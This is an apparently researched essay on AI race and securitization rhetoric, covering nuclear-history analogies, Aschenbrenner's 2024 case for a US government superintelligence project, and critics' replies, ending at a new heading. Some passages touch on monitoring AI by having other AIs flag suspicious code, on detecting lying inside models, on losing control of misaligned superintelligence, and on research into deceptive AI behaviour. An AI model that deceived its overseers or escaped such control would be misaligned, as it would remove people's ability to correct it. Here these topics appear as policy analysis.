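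Making humanity the referent object brings its own dangers. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, proposed in 2020 to put humanity's survival at the centre of security policy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, replied that somebody would have to speak for humanity, and that a powerful few might pass off their own interests as everyone's. They also worried about treating distant risks as immediate threats. If the mere possibility of a future catastrophe justifies emergency powers, it is hard to say when the emergency would end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think points towards global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

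A ban on superintelligence would raise a milder version of this problem. Somebody would have to know what the world's largest computing centres were doing and have the power to shut them down, though that is much less intrusive than watching everybody. A campaigner who warns of a threat to humanity rather than to the nation may avoid encouraging a race but still encourage the concentration of power.

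### Why states fail to protect humanity

Sears finished his doctoral dissertation, on why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone, shortly before he died in March 2023. According to the abstract, included in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined three cases closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

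He also considered seven other cases more briefly, according to Futerman's summary: the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity. Each of the ten cases involved a plausible danger to humanity that somebody had tried to get states to treat as one. Futerman lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons as successes or partial successes, and the control of atomic energy as a failure that began with some promise.

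In Sears's explanation, the great powers have to agree to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, because no world authority can do so. Within each of them, two accounts of the danger compete. In one, humanity is under threat and everyone must show restraint, while in the other, the nation is under threat and must be strong. Sears thought that three conditions determine which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, the influence and interests of each side's domestic advocates, and what political leaders believe. When these favour the national account, he wrote, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat."

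Even a plan to control atomic energy for the good of humanity was seen as favouring one side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the years just after the Second World War, when there were serious proposals for nations to hand over all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The United States put a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. The literature also attributes the plan's failure to excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and political manoeuvring inside the United States.

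Using Sears's study to show that national security language is dangerous raises a logical problem. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case where a credible speaker presents something as a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger. The danger therefore persists in every failure by definition. Futerman had written that if national framing leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. A commenter objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly, and that the real question was whether the national framing *causes* the failure. He also called the definition "quite slippery", since he could imagine a macrosecuritization failing while states still took effective action.

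The remaining evidence is a pattern across ten cases, in which other things vary along with the language. Refrigerants that destroy ozone have little military value, so a country could give them up without fearing that its neighbours would conquer it. The atomic bomb had great military value, so giving it up would have raised that fear however people described the bomb. A bitter rivalry between great powers could also produce both the talk of national survival and the failure to cooperate, in which case the talk would be more a symptom of the rivalry than a cause of the failure.

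Sears's three conditions suggest that if the balance of power and presidents' convictions largely determine which account wins, a few researchers who avoid mentioning China will not change much. They might have more influence if leaders are undecided or officials depend on their expertise.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears, adds an explanation that depends less on rhetoric. The forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarises the argument. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity at all. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. Such proposals only half persuaded President Harry Truman, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time most people recognised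 the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapons and would have found them hard to give up.

Nuclear weapons also seemed to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to the next. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. According to the post, AI may follow the same pattern if the danger in any one year looks small. This explanation does not require hostility toward foreigners. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) also gives a structural explanation, finding that policy makers in a system of separate states are inclined to "eternalize" global threats.

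### The German bomb

The case that comes up most often in discussions of AI is the atomic bomb. Haydn Belfield recounts it in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and the memoir of the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he could see what it might lead to. Then German scientists split the uranium atom, and Szilard, a Jewish refugee from Hitler, concluded that Germany might build a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. In securitization theory's terms, Szilard had a threat and a remedy but little standing with a president, and Einstein's signature made up for that.

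Roosevelt did not approve the atomic project until 9 October 1941, more than two years after the letter, when Germany had already overrun much of Europe. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American economic output in a year.

Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working on it thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Labour and raw materials were short, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, couldn't promise that the reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war, so for three years the Americans had no real competitor.

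Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so. By Ellsberg's account, he was threatened with deportation if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, in case others followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender and Truman had personally decided to use it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

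Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. In peacetime the United States might not have spent so much on the bomb, and the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because its spies had penetrated the American project. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, he suggests, the chances of international control might have been better. Nobody can check this counterfactual, and it may overstate the scientists' influence, since the war itself might have forced the decision to build the bomb.

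Several readers replied that Szilard was right to act on what he knew. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been appalling, and the scientists couldn't rule it out in 1939. Belfield agrees the decision was defensible at the time, but he is more troubled that the project continued after better information arrived. A commenter pointed out that Rotblat had no special access, and that the others at Los Alamos could have drawn the same conclusion.

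Szilard was right about Hitler's character, but the reason for hurrying was his mistaken belief that Hitler was close to a bomb. So the story does not show that people should keep quiet about tyrants. The United States might have started the project anyway, as insurance, but it would have been better placed to stop if it had considered what to do if the German programme turned out not to exist.

### Four missiles

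Ellsberg lived through a similar mistake. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks after its first successful test of an intercontinental missile. In November an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force, believed it. If the Soviets had enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground, they could attack, or threaten to attack, without fear of retaliation.

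The US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1960 or 1961, and they expected thousands later in the decade. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

Ellsberg concluded that the error went beyond the number of missiles. The Soviets could have built many more when doing so would have given them the greatest advantage, but had chosen not to. That cast doubt on the belief that they were bent on world conquest, which had made the missile gap so frightening. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

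Belfield guesses that the false alarm brought forward the build-up of long-range missiles by about five years. Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that because of these missiles, a president may have only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. As with the German bomb, learning the truth did not stop the build-up.

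Secrecy helped the mistaken belief in a missile gap persist. The army and navy had doubted the gap, but their dissent got little attention, and officials classified the new estimate above top secret. Analysts who had spent years on the problem also had reasons to keep believing in the gap. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, among colleagues who thought they were saving the world, and he declined the generous pension because he didn't expect to live to collect it. Belfield expects people in AI safety to find this familiar.

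However, this case differs from the pessimists' situation in an important way, because nobody outside the government had to frighten it. The air force and the intelligence agencies produced the alarming numbers, and analysts with security clearances worked out what they implied. A defence establishment that can do this by itself may not need much help from people who write about AI risk, though it might need their help to get the numbers right. Belfield mainly recommends finding out whether the rival is really sprinting before joining a sprint, for example by watching where its computing power is going and whether its best researchers have stopped publishing.

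Belfield chose both stories because they are about overestimates. Critics pointed out that Americans have also underestimated their rivals, for instance by expecting the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and made no claim about which error is more common. His cases show that clever and decent people can talk themselves into a race that isn't happening, but nobody in the discussion had counted how often they do.

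### A warning that reached the wrong reader

Warnings about biological weapons may have done harm more directly. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's closest ally, wrote a memo about them to al-Qaeda's military chief. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Zawahiri wrote that his side became aware of these weapons only because the enemy repeatedly expressed concern about how easily they could be made.

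That testimony is unusually clear, but it is one man's remark about how an idea arose, and it doesn't show that al-Qaeda would not have had the idea otherwise. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 had been reported worldwide and would have suggested much the same thing to anyone looking for ideas. A commenter on Belfield's essay similarly says, without giving a source, that Japan's germ warfare programme "supposedly" began because Westerners were writing about the danger and calling for a ban.

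The al-Qaeda case is an example of an attention hazard. The warnings gave a hostile reader an idea, but they did not start a race between governments to develop anything. If the warnings did harm, it was by mentioning that the weapons were easy to make, and a speaker could have named al-Qaeda as a danger without adding that. The lesson applies poorly to AI in general, because nobody needs a warning to learn that AI exists and is powerful. It applies better to particular methods of attack that few people have thought of.

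### What AI does not share with the bomb

In 1939 no company was building an atomic bomb, and only a government would have bought one. The Manhattan Project could not have happened without the state, so the people who persuaded the state to act made an enormous difference. By contrast, private firms were building advanced AI for profit long before most politicians took an interest. Belfield calculated in 2022 that an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost about $84 billion a year. American technology companies have since spent more than that on AI in a single year, without any government project.

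Commerce has already started the AI race, so a warning about misuse would be less to blame than Szilard's letter. The analogy is stronger in another way, because a frightened government could add its own money to the firms', excuse them from safety rules or hide their work from outside critics. It could also restrict what they release, since national security officials are used to controlling dangerous things and do not always want more of them.

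Hatz found other differences between AI and nuclear weapons in the literature. AI is software with thousands of civilian uses, so most scholars she reviewed don't think the competition as a whole counts as an arms race, even if parts of it do. Software is also harder for governments to inspect than uranium, which makes a gap easier to imagine. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings's point that a country can fake progress in AI quite easily, whereas Khrushchev's missile sites could be photographed. Hiroshima also showed what an atomic bomb does, while experts still disagree about what superintelligence would do.

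The superpowers also showed some restraint over nuclear weapons. In 1968 they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of these weapons. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, this became possible because each superpower could already destroy the other, and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Neither had to put humanity ahead of the nation to see that advantage. This counts against a simple reading of Sears, in which national security talk crowds out cooperation. The treaty is less encouraging for anyone who wants to stop superintelligence altogether, because it restrained other countries much more than it restrained the superpowers, which went on building warheads for years.

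Biological weapons come closer to what pessimists want. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks. It could do without them because it also had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet leadership assumed that the Americans were cheating. Belfield writes that the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly to keep up with the supposed American one.

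## The 2024 essays for a government AGI project and the replies

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, online in June 2024. He predicted that the United States government would take charge of building superintelligence and urged it to start early. He had spent the previous year at OpenAI, researching how to control AI that is smarter than people. A sceptical article in Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essays' thesis.

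### The case for a government project

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's argument starts with a forecast that AI could do any remote job, including AI research, by about 2027. He based this on recent trends in computing power, spending, algorithms and energy use. He expects that AI systems doing AI research would then make progress so quickly that superintelligence would arrive about a year later.

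He then argues in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would win wars, and he draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He expects superintelligence to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

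Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already deployed its better equipment. A country that has just invented new equipment still has to manufacture it. Sam Harsimony, who disputed the military claim, thought a few years was too short for that. Aschenbrenner's answer is that AI would also run the factories.

In 2024 he thought Chinese AI models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its methods. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese chips delivered two to three times less performance for the money, but a determined government could afford the extra cost. Better American algorithms might soon be equivalent to a tenfold or hundredfold advantage in computing power, but only if they stayed secret.

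In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He pointed out that Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0, on a scale where level 4 would offer some chance of stopping the most capable states. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever copies it gets the result of all the work that went into it. He worried most that China might steal an AI able to do AI research just before such systems began making rapid progress, which would erase the American lead at once.

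Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so if one side cheated and built more, the other could still retaliate. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because the first country to build some in secret would have the only ones. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be fragile in the same way, since a lead of a few months might be decisive. He adds that by the time both governments understood the danger well enough to want a treaty, they would also understand what they stood to gain by winning.

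In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner concludes that private companies cannot handle superintelligence, because they can't keep out Chinese spies and competition would push them to hurry. He also fears concentrated power at home, and thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, "regardless of the Administration". The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, and the Pentagon might deal with them roughly as it deals with Boeing. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, to avoid keeping Congress in the dark as the Manhattan Project did.

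The last step in his argument is that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. With a two-month lead, he writes, the Americans would have no margin and would almost certainly race ahead. A two-year lead would let them pause for six months at a critical moment, or spend much of their computing power on alignment research. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

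### What the case assumes about China and about alignment

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody has thought of. He also warns against underrating authoritarianism, which superintelligence might sustain for billions of years.

Aschenbrenner argues for hurrying because of what a Chinese dictatorship might do with superintelligence. He says a ruler with obedient robot police and nearly perfect lie detectors would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He says he does not know the Chinese leaders' intentions, and allows that they might leave other countries alone even if they had superintelligence. But he does not want to take that risk, and points to the camps for Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

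He also fears that North Korea or terrorists would use stolen AI to develop biological weapons. This fear is a reason to guard the laboratories better, which does not require building AI faster. Several of his critics, including some who rejected nearly everything else he argued, agreed with him about security.

His assumptions about alignment are more hopeful, though not complacent. Developers now control models mainly by training them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Aschenbrenner says this will stop working once models produce work people can't judge, such as a million lines of code in a programming language the AI has just invented. He hopes several partial remedies will be enough for the first systems that are somewhat smarter than people. For example, other AIs could point out suspicious lines of code, and researchers could look for signs of lying inside the model.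 Millions of those first systems would then work out how to align their far more intelligent successors.

He is "incredibly bullish" that the problem can be solved, but finds it terrifying that there may be less than a year between human-level AI and vastly superior AI. In a footnote, he admits that muddling through is in some sense a terrible plan, given the stakes.

The lead Aschenbrenner wants is supposed to prevent Chinese domination and give researchers time to work on alignment. The second purpose requires that a few extra months of research be enough. It also requires the people in charge to notice when they should stop, and to stop even while a rival they regard as a threat to the free world's survival keeps going. If alignment is too hard to solve in those months, a government that has done everything Aschenbrenner asks will build dangerous AI first and lose control of it.

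### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He recommended an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, develop it quickly and deny its adversaries the best chips. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he wanted the coalition to gain leverage both from "robust military superiority" and from sharing AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy.

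Aschenbrenner's plan has similar parts. He models its inner circle of allies on the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. His model for dealing with everyone else is Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the weapons. The main difference is that Amodei proposed that companies like his own keep developing AI quickly on behalf of the democracies, and did not ask the state to take over the laboratories.

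Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. A hostile review in *Current Affairs* objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, even though the military that would get this power answers to an American president whom the magazine considers an aggressor. Both plans depend on the winner behaving well when nobody can stop it. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner can choose who will be president then, though this does not make a Chinese victory any more attractive.

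### A prize or a doomsday device

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote the reply closest to the alignment pessimists' own view. He thought Aschenbrenner's arguments for short timelines had many flaws, but agreed that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away rather than 50, that mistakes could kill everyone, and that the laboratories were not taking this seriously. He also praised Aschenbrenner for speaking plainly about a subject that most public writing plays down.

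Aschenbrenner presents superintelligence as a weapon to win, but Bensinger disagreed that anyone can control it and saw it as a doomsday device. He said the technical field is very young and has only guesses and half-finished ideas. If development continues like this, he argued, the normal result is that whoever builds superintelligence kills everyone, including themselves.

Bensinger still called AI a matter of national security, but one in which a country has found a way to destroy itself and everyone else rather than an advantage. A pessimist can therefore use a defence ministry's own terms to argue for the opposite policy. Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans until people are in a radically different position. If some governments weren't yet convinced, a first step would be to confine advanced AI development to a few monitored computing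 centres, with the same rules for every signatory and no exceptions for governments.

In the discussion that followed, Bensinger compared what the two plans require of governments. The project needs a huge bureaucracy to make several scientific breakthroughs in a few years, which he likened to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. A ban needs governments to prohibit something, which they do all the time, and it would still work if they overreacted. This comparison makes a ban look a little too easy, since governments would have to maintain it for years despite a strong temptation to cheat. But it is fair to say that a ban does not depend on scientific discoveries arriving on time.

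The government Aschenbrenner imagines is also odd. It has to understand the danger well enough to stop at the right moment during the race, yet it never concludes that it should avoid the race. He could reply that it fully understands the danger but can't trust China, in which case the disagreement is again about treaties.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, made a similar case against Amodei's entente in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that the strategy is against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He called the competition a suicide race because, if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it, whereas the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser.

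### The charge of a self-fulfilling prophecy

Aschenbrenner had said that his main claim, that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not, was descriptive. In a July 2024 reply, Gideon Futerman argued that such a claim helps bring about what it describes. In his view, a government project is likely only if officials come to see AI as a threat to the nation, and Aschenbrenner's essays were meant to persuade them that it is one.

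He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly meant the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to an existential race with China. The count is a fair measure of emphasis, although Aschenbrenner also devotes a long chapter to alignment, where he rarely needs either term. It doesn't measure what effect the essays had.

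Futerman drew on Sears's finding that national framings tend to defeat attempts to protect humanity. He argued more specifically that a government would struggle to use its lead for safety. To get the project, its supporters must persuade officials that survival depends on staying ahead, and they must later persuade the same officials that it is all right to stop. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for this worry, since it continued after the German bomb turned out not to exist.

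Futerman's reply also warned, as *The Manhattan Trap* later did, that a rival might attack the project before it succeeded. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous. Futerman also saw hope in this danger, because two states that know neither can safely win may prefer that nobody builds AGI.

Futerman also argued that if AGI was going to cost as much as Aschenbrenner said, perhaps nobody would fund it without a national emergency, so avoiding the emergency would delay AGI by years. This argument has held up less well, because companies have since spent enormous sums on AI without a national emergency.

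Other readers split over the tone. One, who shared much of the forecast, objected to words such as "inevitable" and to the suggestion that only a few hundred people understood what was coming. This reader thought the series seemed designed to bring about the future it predicted. Someone replied that these were factual claims, and that anyone who thought them false should say why. That would be a good answer for most forecasts, but a forecast about what governments will do can come true partly because officials believe it. Its accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether publishing it was wise.

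### Whether the essays would wake China

Futerman was mainly concerned with American officials. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, thought about what would happen in Beijing after American officials were convinced. He sorted the possibilities by whether alignment can be solved soon and whether China pays attention to AI:

| | China does not focus on AI | China focuses on AI |
|---|---|---|
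| **Alignment is solvable soon** | Build AI for its benefits, with no rival to beat | Secure the laboratories and race, as Aschenbrenner advises |
| **Alignment is not solvable soon** | The United States can slow down by itself | Seek an agreement, or race towards an AI that nobody controls |

Chinese attention makes things worse in both rows, so Hanania wanted to avoid attracting it and feared that the essays would attract it. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem, Aschenbrenner acknowledged a tough trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him.

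Hanania thought that hope missed the danger. He argued that if American policymakers come to assume that AI is mainly a security matter, their Chinese counterparts will adopt the same assumption from them, even if Xi Jinping never reads the essays. He gave several examples of China importing Western ideas, including the one-child policy, which he traced to Western alarm about overpopulation. He also recalled a class in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer described telling Chinese audiences that conflict with the United States was practically inevitable. Hanania considered this an ideal example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

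Hanania's best example is genetic engineering. China has stricter rules than the United States on surrogacy and embryo selection, although Western enthusiasts had warned that it would soon be breeding superior children, unhindered by Western ethics. It sentenced He Jiankui, the first scientist to create gene-edited babies, to three years in prison after an outcry among Western ethicists. Hanania thinks officials often do what their peers abroad consider appropriate, instead of calculating what would make their country powerful. He suspects China would have taken up embryo selection if Western governments had spent twenty years describing it as a security matter.

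These examples make the mechanism plausible, but Hanania picked them to illustrate it and didn't look for cases where China ignored Western fashions. AI is also harder to overlook than embryo selection. It earns a lot of money, and Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China well before Aschenbrenner wrote, so Chinese leaders could already tell that American officials thought AI mattered for security.

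Hanania's advice was to quietly improve security at the laboratories. That would still allow most of what Aschenbrenner wanted in the short term. A quiet approach is less practical for the full project, because Congress would not approve trillions of dollars without an explanation of what they were for.

### How much a lead is worth

Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed reply and showed Aschenbrenner a draft. He found that their views were closer than he had thought. Both men reject the idea that America must do everything in its power to win, though readers could easily take the essays to mean that. As Mowshowitz restates it, Aschenbrenner's view is that a close race would almost certainly end badly, and that only a government effort with good security can prevent one.

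Mowshowitz attached rough probabilities to the steps, warning that they were tentative and not all consistent with one another. He gave a 20% chance that aligning superintelligence is an ordinary engineering problem. He put developers' chance of solving alignment at about 40% if they had several extra years and generally good conditions, and at about 10% if they had little time and no solution already in hand.

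On these figures, a long lead quadruples the chance of success, which strongly supports Aschenbrenner's case, but even with one the plan is more likely to fail than succeed. Developers may not recognise the dangerous system before they build it, and Mowshowitz thought they would probably get only one chance to pause. He concluded that America shouldn't push towards superintelligence faster, although he admitted that better plans were hard to find.

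He was also less afraid of a Chinese victory than Aschenbrenner was. He thought there was about a 25% chance that China, if it kept control of its AI, would create a dystopia where America would not. In the race models' terms, his enmity was lower, so he saw less reason to accept danger in order to win.

Aschenbrenner's plan aims to widen the United States' lead over China, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's safety also depends on how much the pursuer fears the leader winning. If the plan convinces China's leaders that an American victory would leave them permanently powerless, the gain in safety could vanish. The promise not to interfere in China's affairs is meant to reassure them, but the United States would make it only once it was certain to win, when nothing would force it to keep its word.

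Mowshowitz allowed, however, that a government project might be no faster than what companies were already doing, since it might replace several competing projects and the officials in control could slow it down. This complicates the fear that securitization speeds up AI, because securitization could bring a country's AI projects more money but also slow them with secrecy and security checks. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories should accept a 10% slowdown for better security, because progressing somewhat more slowly is better than having a lead that China can steal.

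### What the defenders answered

The essays had defenders even among people worried about alignment. One commenter under Futerman's reply agreed that Aschenbrenner had not seriously considered treating AGI as a threat to humanity, and that his talk of inevitability was therefore wrong. But the commenter still thought Aschenbrenner was probably right about the best course, since Futerman had shown that there was an alternative but not that it would work.

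Another commenter was moving towards Aschenbrenner's position because of American politics. By July 2024 Donald Trump looked likely to return to power, and his running mate, J. D. Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. The commenter thought national security officials might be the only people worried about AI whom Republicans would listen to. Futerman replied that other approaches to governing AI seemed less dangerous than Aschenbrenner's, and that Republicans also care about things other than national security. The commenter then asked what the alternative to Aschenbrenner's approach was if neither a pause nor a shared alarm was likely. The commenter wanted to reach out to security officials without necessarily asking for a Manhattan Project, but expected that doing so would more or less inevitably lead to one.

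Anyone who wants to warn the government without starting a race faces a dilemma, because the officials most able to act on a warning are also the most likely to interpret it as a warning about China.

Critics of Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties pointed out that advanced AI needs very large and visible computing centres. Mowshowitz thought there was at least an even chance that a stable agreement was possible in theory. But he put the chance that no good deal was available at about 60%, rising to 80% once he allowed for both sides having to recognise and accept one. He also worried that calling a deal hopeless helps make it so. A participant in the discussion of Bensinger's reply thought the prospects for a treaty would be very good if both governments became convinced that nobody can control superintelligence, and that Aschenbrenner's position would be stronger if superintelligence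 turned out to be controllable.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear disarmament depends on the same question. A country that secretly builds the only atomic bombs can threaten others with them, but a country that secretly builds a superintelligence it can't control destroys itself along with everyone else. A government that knew this would not be tempted to cheat. But each government would have to be sure that the other knew it too, and that neither had scientists who believed they had solved the control problem.

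### Five per cent or ninety

One reader of the exchange with Bensinger thought the two sides disagreed mainly about the chance of doom. The reader wrote that in Aschenbrenner's "5% world", spending years seeking a worldwide ban that will probably fail is riskier than building AGI, while in MIRI's "90% world" building it is riskier. Aschenbrenner had given the 5% figure the year before, and 90% was the reader's shorthand for MIRI's view.

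A made-up example shows how much the choice between a government project and a campaign for a ban depends on these numbers. Suppose the project kills everyone with probability d and otherwise produces a good future, worth 1. The campaign succeeds with probability p, leaving a world without superintelligence, worth 0.8. If the campaign fails, the project starts late and is worth half as much. The project's expected value is then 1 − d, and the campaign's is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p)(1 − d).

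If d is 5%, the project is better even if the ban is certain to succeed. If d is 50%, the campaign is better when its chance of success is above about 45%. If d is 90%, a chance of about 7% is enough. So Aschenbrenner and Bensinger could agree completely about China and about the odds of getting a ban, and still recommend opposite policies. (Bensinger wants the ban to last only until people know how to build such a machine safely, which would make it worth more than 0.8 to an optimist.)

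For people whose estimates of doom fall in the middle of the range, the choice depends heavily on whether a ban is achievable. Someone who thinks the chance of doom is 50% should favour the project if a ban has a 20% chance of being achieved, and the campaign if it has a 60% chance. Many people in the field hold views in that range, and the argument about treaties is as important for them as the one about alignment. The reader who named the crux had little hope that either side would change its mind, because so much depended on each side's prior beliefs.

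MIRI also assessed the plan in more detail in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher examine a "US National Project" based on the ideas of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They consider the danger of losing control of AI alongside misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in, in which a bad regime becomes permanent. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep powerful AI away from terrorists, and avoid building a misaligned system. It would then have to turn its lead into lasting control over AI worldwide without letting anyone inside it seize power. Barnett and Scher conclude that some of these tasks look so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous. They favor building an international ability to halt AI development instead.

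A plan that needs many things to go right can fail even if each of them is likely. Six independent steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only about 26% of the time. The steps here are not independent, since a competent government would do better at most of them. The same reasoning also counts against a ban, which needs agreement, inspections and enforcement all to work. MIRI's reasons against racing include misuse, whether by terrorists or by the project's own leaders.

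### The forecasts by the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that those about computing and energy had held up better than those about politics. That fits his method, since he made the technical forecasts by extending trends that had been steady for years, and government behaviour had no such trend.

He expected AI to surpass people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it has. His date for AGI, about 2027, has not yet arrived. He thought fear would spread in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. An official commission, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, backed the idea much sooner, calling in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized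 AGI Project*, 2025). But by December 2026 the leading laboratories had not merged into a national effort and were still competing.

Dubach also notes that the United States loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed commercial deals that would be unexpected on Aschenbrenner's account. A government convinced that its survival depended on staying ahead of China in AI would be unlikely to sell China better chips. Officials either did not believe Aschenbrenner's argument or let commercial interests override it. Hanania had predicted something like this when he wrote that Aschenbrenner overestimated Washington's ability to pursue a clear goal.

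The prediction that key secrets would leak to China by the middle of 2026 is hard to check, because successful spies don't disclose what they have taken. The size of the American lead is easier to judge. By late 2026 the best openly available models were Chinese and some months behind the American frontier, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected open models to trail by a couple of years. He thought a two-year lead would allow caution and a two-month lead would allow none, so a gap of months counts against his plan even if his assumptions about alignment are right. Dubach adds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened those assumptions.

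If a government project begins in 2027 or 2028, it will confirm the prediction Aschenbrenner considered most important, but it won't show whether he foresaw the project or helped cause it. Determining that would require evidence of who read the essays and whether officials acted differently as a result.

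## Whether the rhetoric changed opinion and policy

Researchers can seldom trace a government's decision to a single warning. But they have counted the words officials use about AI and tested how people respond to talk of a race. By the end of 2026, the American government had also taken several actions that can be compared with the racing and securitization that people feared.

### What officials wrote

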